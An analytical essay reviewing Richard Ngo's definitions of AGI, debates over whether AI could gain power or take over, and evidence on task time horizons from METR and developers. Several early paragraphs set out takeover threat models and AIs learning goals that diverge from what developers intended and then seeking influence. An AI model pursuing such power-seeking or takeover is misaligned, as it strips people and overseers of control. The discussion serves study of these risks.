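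This second kind of generalisation is less certain than the first. A reader asked Ngo about two of Bostrom's examples, an AI that turns the solar system into computers to settle a mathematical question and one that turns the Earth into paperclips. Ngo replied that the examples leave out what it means to give an AI a goal. If developers reward an AI for solving maths problems, and it can only think about them during training, its goal may be to solve problems by thinking rather than by any available means. He compared this to a person who wants a coffee. Ordering ten would slightly raise the chance of getting one, but most people don't do it, partly to save money but also because they just want a coffee and don't think of it as maximising a probability. Ngo said that an AI might treat all of its goals this way, and that he was unsure which way training would go.

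Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher who commented on the draft, brought up fine-tuning in the real world. If developers keep training an AI on the actual job, less depends on how its goals carry over from a simulation, and people get a chance to correct it. But this training would also reward whatever works in the real world over longer periods, which may include acquiring influence.

An AI with large-scale goals is dangerous to people only if those goals are the wrong ones. Ngo notes that a highly agentic AI whose goal is to remain subordinate to humans might never seek power. A more intelligent AI is also less likely to misunderstand instructions, which reduces one cause of conflict. Ngo's main concern is that AIs will understand what people want but not care, because training gave them other motivations. Developers have to express what they want as a reward, and concepts such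 as honesty or consent are hard to define precisely enough for that. An AI can also learn a goal that was only correlated with the intended one during training. Ngo's definition of intelligence does not imply anything about how often either problem will occur.

### From intelligence to power

Ngo accepts that one modern person could not conquer the Stone Age world. They would know about steel and antibiotics but would have no mines, furnaces or laboratories, and would have to persuade strangers to help build them. So a large lead in knowledge or intelligence doesn't by itself bring control. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* makes a similar point about groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but with many people like him, Britain was able to build an empire. The essay predicts that automated companies will outcompete everybody else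 in the usual capitalist way, not that a single AI will outthink the world.

The history of conquest is less reassuring. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that small European forces quickly subdued huge regions with technology and strategy that were better than their opponents', but not vastly better. These forces had local allies, the backing of a trading civilisation and, in the Americas, the help of smallpox, so they were much better placed than a lone time traveller. But an AGI would not start from nothing either. It could use an existing industrial economy, hire people, and run as many copies of itself as it could get computers for. So the Stone Age example, though good evidence against takeover by one isolated genius, is weak evidence against takeover by a collective AGI.

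Ngo describes two ways in which AIs might gain control. In the first, which he takes from Christiano, AGIs gradually gain influence in existing companies and institutions, and people lose power because they are less competitive at important tasks. In the second, which he associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single AGI makes technological breakthroughs that let it seize power largely outside the normal economy. The outcome depends on four factors that are separate from the definition of intelligence: how quickly AIs improve, how well people understand what AIs are thinking, how tightly they restrict the AIs they use, and how well they coordinate.

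The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the comparison with a species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they write that both utopian and dystopian visions tend to treat AI as something like a separate species, whereas they see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of. A normal technology can still have enormous effects, since they count electricity and the internet as examples. Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explained that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, a better algorithm doesn't give an AI permission to trade or access to a power grid. For this reason they don't expect recursive improvement to lead to superintelligence, and they think people can keep AIs under control without aligning them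 first.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a writer who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, answered that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Ngo makes a similar argument about mathematics and language. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from mastery of tools, including AI, and not from biology, so progress in AI improves human performance too.

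The reply identifies a gap in Ngo's standard for superintelligence, which compares an AI with a humanity that has no advanced AI of its own. An AI could meet that standard and still be less powerful than people who have other AIs working for them. But this protects people only if those other AIs' goals don't conflict with theirs, so the reply depends on whether the premise about conflicting goals is true.

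*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of inferring that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually, and then that it is normal because it is continuous. The author thinks that controlling AI may well require technical breakthroughs. The criticism of the argument from gradualness is fair, because Christiano's scenario is gradual too. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that one AGI will suddenly seize the world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that companies and governments will hand over their decisions bit by bit. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can maintain limits from outside. But they say both that these limits are external and that they should be, and competitors may be tempted to loosen them.

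*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees AIs that act as oracles, to which chief executives could defer on most or all of the big decisions in running a company. Such an AI would have roughly the ability that Ngo used to illustrate AGI, though the executive would still have the legal authority to overrule it. Ngo allows that AIs might gain power without seeking it, because people give it to them, but he leaves that possibility largely outside his report. It would require only that executives find they do worse whenever they ignore an AI's advice, and not the six traits or an initial conflict of goals.

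## How the definition has fared from 2022 to 2026

In his 2022 interview with Filan, Ngo called general intelligence a "pre-paradigmatic concept", one that still lacks a detailed theory, but he thought developers might reach it by scaling up neural networks, without a big change of method. He deferred to a forecast with a median arrival date of around 2045 or 2050. Filan asked whether AGI would need real reasoning and not just pattern recognition. Ngo said it would, but he thought reasoning was largely a kind of pattern matching, so developers wouldn't necessarily have to build it in separately.

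A year later, Ngo turned one of the signs of generality he had mentioned to Filan, coherent action over long periods, into a scale for measuring AGI.

### AGI by task length

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Ngo proposed treating AGI as a spectrum instead of a threshold. A system is a *t*-AGI if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have only time *t* per task. The AI has no time limit.

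| Time the experts get | Examples of tasks on which the AI has to beat them |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in images |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up facts |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, diagnosing patients, most tasks in office jobs |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing apps, running experiments |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing an operating system, mastering a new field |
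| 1 year | Practically everything |

The scale stops at a year because Ngo thinks people can almost always divide a longer project, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. He extends the scale to superintelligence by adding a second variable, the number of people. A (*t*, *n*)-AGI beats any group of *n* humans working together on a task for time *t*, and he usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. This is close to his 2020 standard of outperforming all of humanity.

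Ngo chose time because he thinks staying coherent is very difficult, even for humans, although evolution presumably selected us for it. Also, the longer a language model works, the less its situation resembles anything in its training. Practising long tasks takes more computing power and real time too, so developers can't collect as much data. This is a more general form of his 2020 argument about chief executives.

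The new definition of AGI depends only on performance, unlike the 2020 one, so a system could be a 1-month AGI without generalising at all.

One commenter objected that a time limit doesn't account for what the expert learned beforehand. The commenter had spent a month or two working out the design of an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. By the end, they could immediately list the consequences of changing a part, even if the question was new. Ngo replied that the fair comparison covers the whole month of research, which in his framework calls for a 1-month AGI. Testing an AI only on questions that one expert has been studying would favour the expert.

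The commenter then argued that some month-long tasks are much harder than others. An AI might soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which takes a person about a month, whereas a month of original lidar research would require new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AIs wouldn't learn to do all one-month tasks at once, but expected the gaps between them to be shorter than someone not using the framework would think. So they disagreed about how well a task's length predicts its difficulty for an AI, compared with the kind of task it is.

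Ngo judged that the systems of 2023 were 1-second AGIs, nearly 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs. Another commenter asked when AIs would act coherently over several days. Ngo counted a day as roughly 10,000 seconds, guessed that *t* would grow tenfold every 18 months, and estimated six to seven years, or 2029 to 2030. The commenter expected growth to speed up, because they thought AIs that had mastered 2,000-second tasks would need little extra training for longer ones and would also accelerate AI research.

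### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a similar measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It has skilled professionals do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time. The AI's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this chance is one half. Since the curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the human time, we can write it as

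$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

- $p(t)$ is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time $t$.
- $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t = h$, the fraction is 1/2.
- $b$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose $h$ is 40 hours and $b$ is 1. The AI then completes half of the 40-hour tasks and 80% of the 10-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. An AI with a long horizon can therefore still fail often at much shorter tasks.

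Like Ngo, METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human, not how long the AI runs. It also excludes tasks that are long only because they are repetitive, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But a 50% horizon of one hour is a much weaker achievement than being a 1-hour AGI, because it requires success only half the time on tasks mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, whereas Ngo requires better performance than most experts on most cognitive tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

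Even within METR's own set of tasks, length predicts success only loosely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that were 90 minutes to 3 hours long, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's next update, was published on 20 November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update shows recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take a person about a working week, and a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

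Ngo's guess of a tenfold increase every 18 months means a doubling every 5.4 months. A doubling every 3.6 months gives a tenfold increase in 12 months, so progress on METR's tasks has been faster than he guessed, and its acceleration fits the commenter's view better. Some evidence also supports the mechanism the commenter proposed. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a METR assessment that found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate. METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the speedup, though it had no controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

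The trend is more reliable than the exact horizons. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the others. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

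Another problem is that Ngo's extrapolation treated every tenfold increase in task length as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

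### Work that nobody can mark automatically

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. For the November update, METR added open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI tests for METR's research, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The best models are improving. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". But METR can't yet say how fast the improvement is, because it has so few tasks of this kind.

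OpenAI has data on more real work. In its September report *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", estimated how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention. The Rundown AI reports that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

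If we assume that tasks in the two groups typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the curve from METR's formula that passes through the two October figures has a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 50% horizon is roughly an eighteenth of the working week that METR's update gives for GPT-6 Astra.

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, sees such gaps as a reason to distrust forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with the horizons that METR's chart would imply for the same models. He estimated the implied horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80% success, they were 33 times the real horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the real horizon at Google. Faisal reports the real horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

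The 80% comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Some of the tasks that employees hand over may be impossible as described, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect agent couldn't get above 80%, and an excellent but imperfect one would have no 80% horizon at all. Real tasks also depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with a company's code. METR itself compares its horizons with the work of a new hire or freelancer, not somebody who knows the project. But this dependence on context supports the commenter with the lidar, since a veteran differs from a new hire mostly in having learned on the job for months.

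The kind of task also matters a great deal. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Some of OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement, although they credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with helping to generate key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

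A smaller test at the research group Epoch AI had a similar result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, although two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led Epoch's index of general capability.

### Which of Ngo's approaches won?

Developers now usually train a leading model in two stages. They first train it to predict a huge amount of varied text, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. They then use reinforcement learning on many tasks, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The first stage fits what Ngo called the generalisation-based approach. The second looks more task-based, because it optimises the model for the tasks it practises. But all the tasks train the same network, so a skill learned on one may help with others.

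Since Drexler published his report, shortly before GPT-2 came out, the leading companies have each built a few large models with very broad abilities. This is closer to what Ngo and Shah expected in 2019 than to Drexler's specialised services. But companies also run enormous numbers of copies of these models, often in short sessions on a limited job. Drexler was therefore partly right, since a model with general abilities can still work as a bounded service.

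Ngo expected the task-based approach to do well wherever data was plentiful, and with reinforcement learning, models can now generate some of that data themselves. A developer with a program that checks proofs doesn't need a large collection of human proofs, because the model can attempt many problems and learn from the ones it gets right. The amount of existing data now matters less than whether new attempts can be checked easily.

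AI has since advanced faster in mathematics than Ngo expected. In 2023 he thought it more likely than not that the best humans would still be better than neural networks at generating scientific breakthroughs, including novel theorems, at the end of 2025, though he expected neural networks to have proved at least one novel theorem by then. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal proofs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) also mentions AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, and a formalisation of the Generalised Riemann Hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean.

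OpenAI's release also shows how important checking is. The day after it came out, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can find such mistakes by reading, and a proof checker can find them automatically, but nobody has an equivalent for business strategy.

Ngo's argument that an AI chief executive would have to generalise therefore still looks sound, but for a slightly different reason, which is that a chief executive's decisions are hard to grade. METR's judgement tasks begin to test whether skills from mathematics and programming will be enough for such work. Opus 5.5's progress at designing tests mildly supports the view that they will, but that progress may not come from transfer, because developers can also train models on people's ratings of open-ended work.

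### Failures on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* tests the opposite end of the difficulty range from research mathematics. Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the prompts form 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations on its wording, objects or layout.

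The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across a family, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Independent errors would cause roughly this drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get four in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). If its errors were all in a few families that it couldn't do at all, it would still get about 97% of the families right. The five models also got at least one answer right in every family. So they seem to have the abilities that the exam tests, but to use them unreliably.

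However, their remaining errors are concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than with text and symbols. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at intuitive visual tasks. Perceptual errors, such as misjudging an object's size or orientation, caused 53% of the failures, while errors of abstract reasoning caused only 5%. When five or more models failed a task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, which suggests a shared weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also exposed consistent weaknesses.

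These results fit the *t*-AGI scale poorly. Ngo lists recognising objects in images as one example of a one-second task, and he thought the systems of 2023 were already 1-second AGIs. Yet models that can complete a week's worth of programming still make visual mistakes that a person would avoid at a glance. They may nevertheless qualify as 1-second AGIs, because Ngo requires an AI to beat experts only on "most" cognitive tasks.

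But, as in 2020, he doesn't list the tasks, and whether a model qualifies can depend on how much each kind of task counts. Suppose a model beats most experts at 95% of one-minute tasks with text and 30% of those with images. If nine-tenths of the tasks on the list involve text and the rest involve images, it beats most experts at 88.5% of them and is easily a 1-minute AGI. If only three-tenths involve text, the figure falls to 49.5% and the model doesn't qualify.
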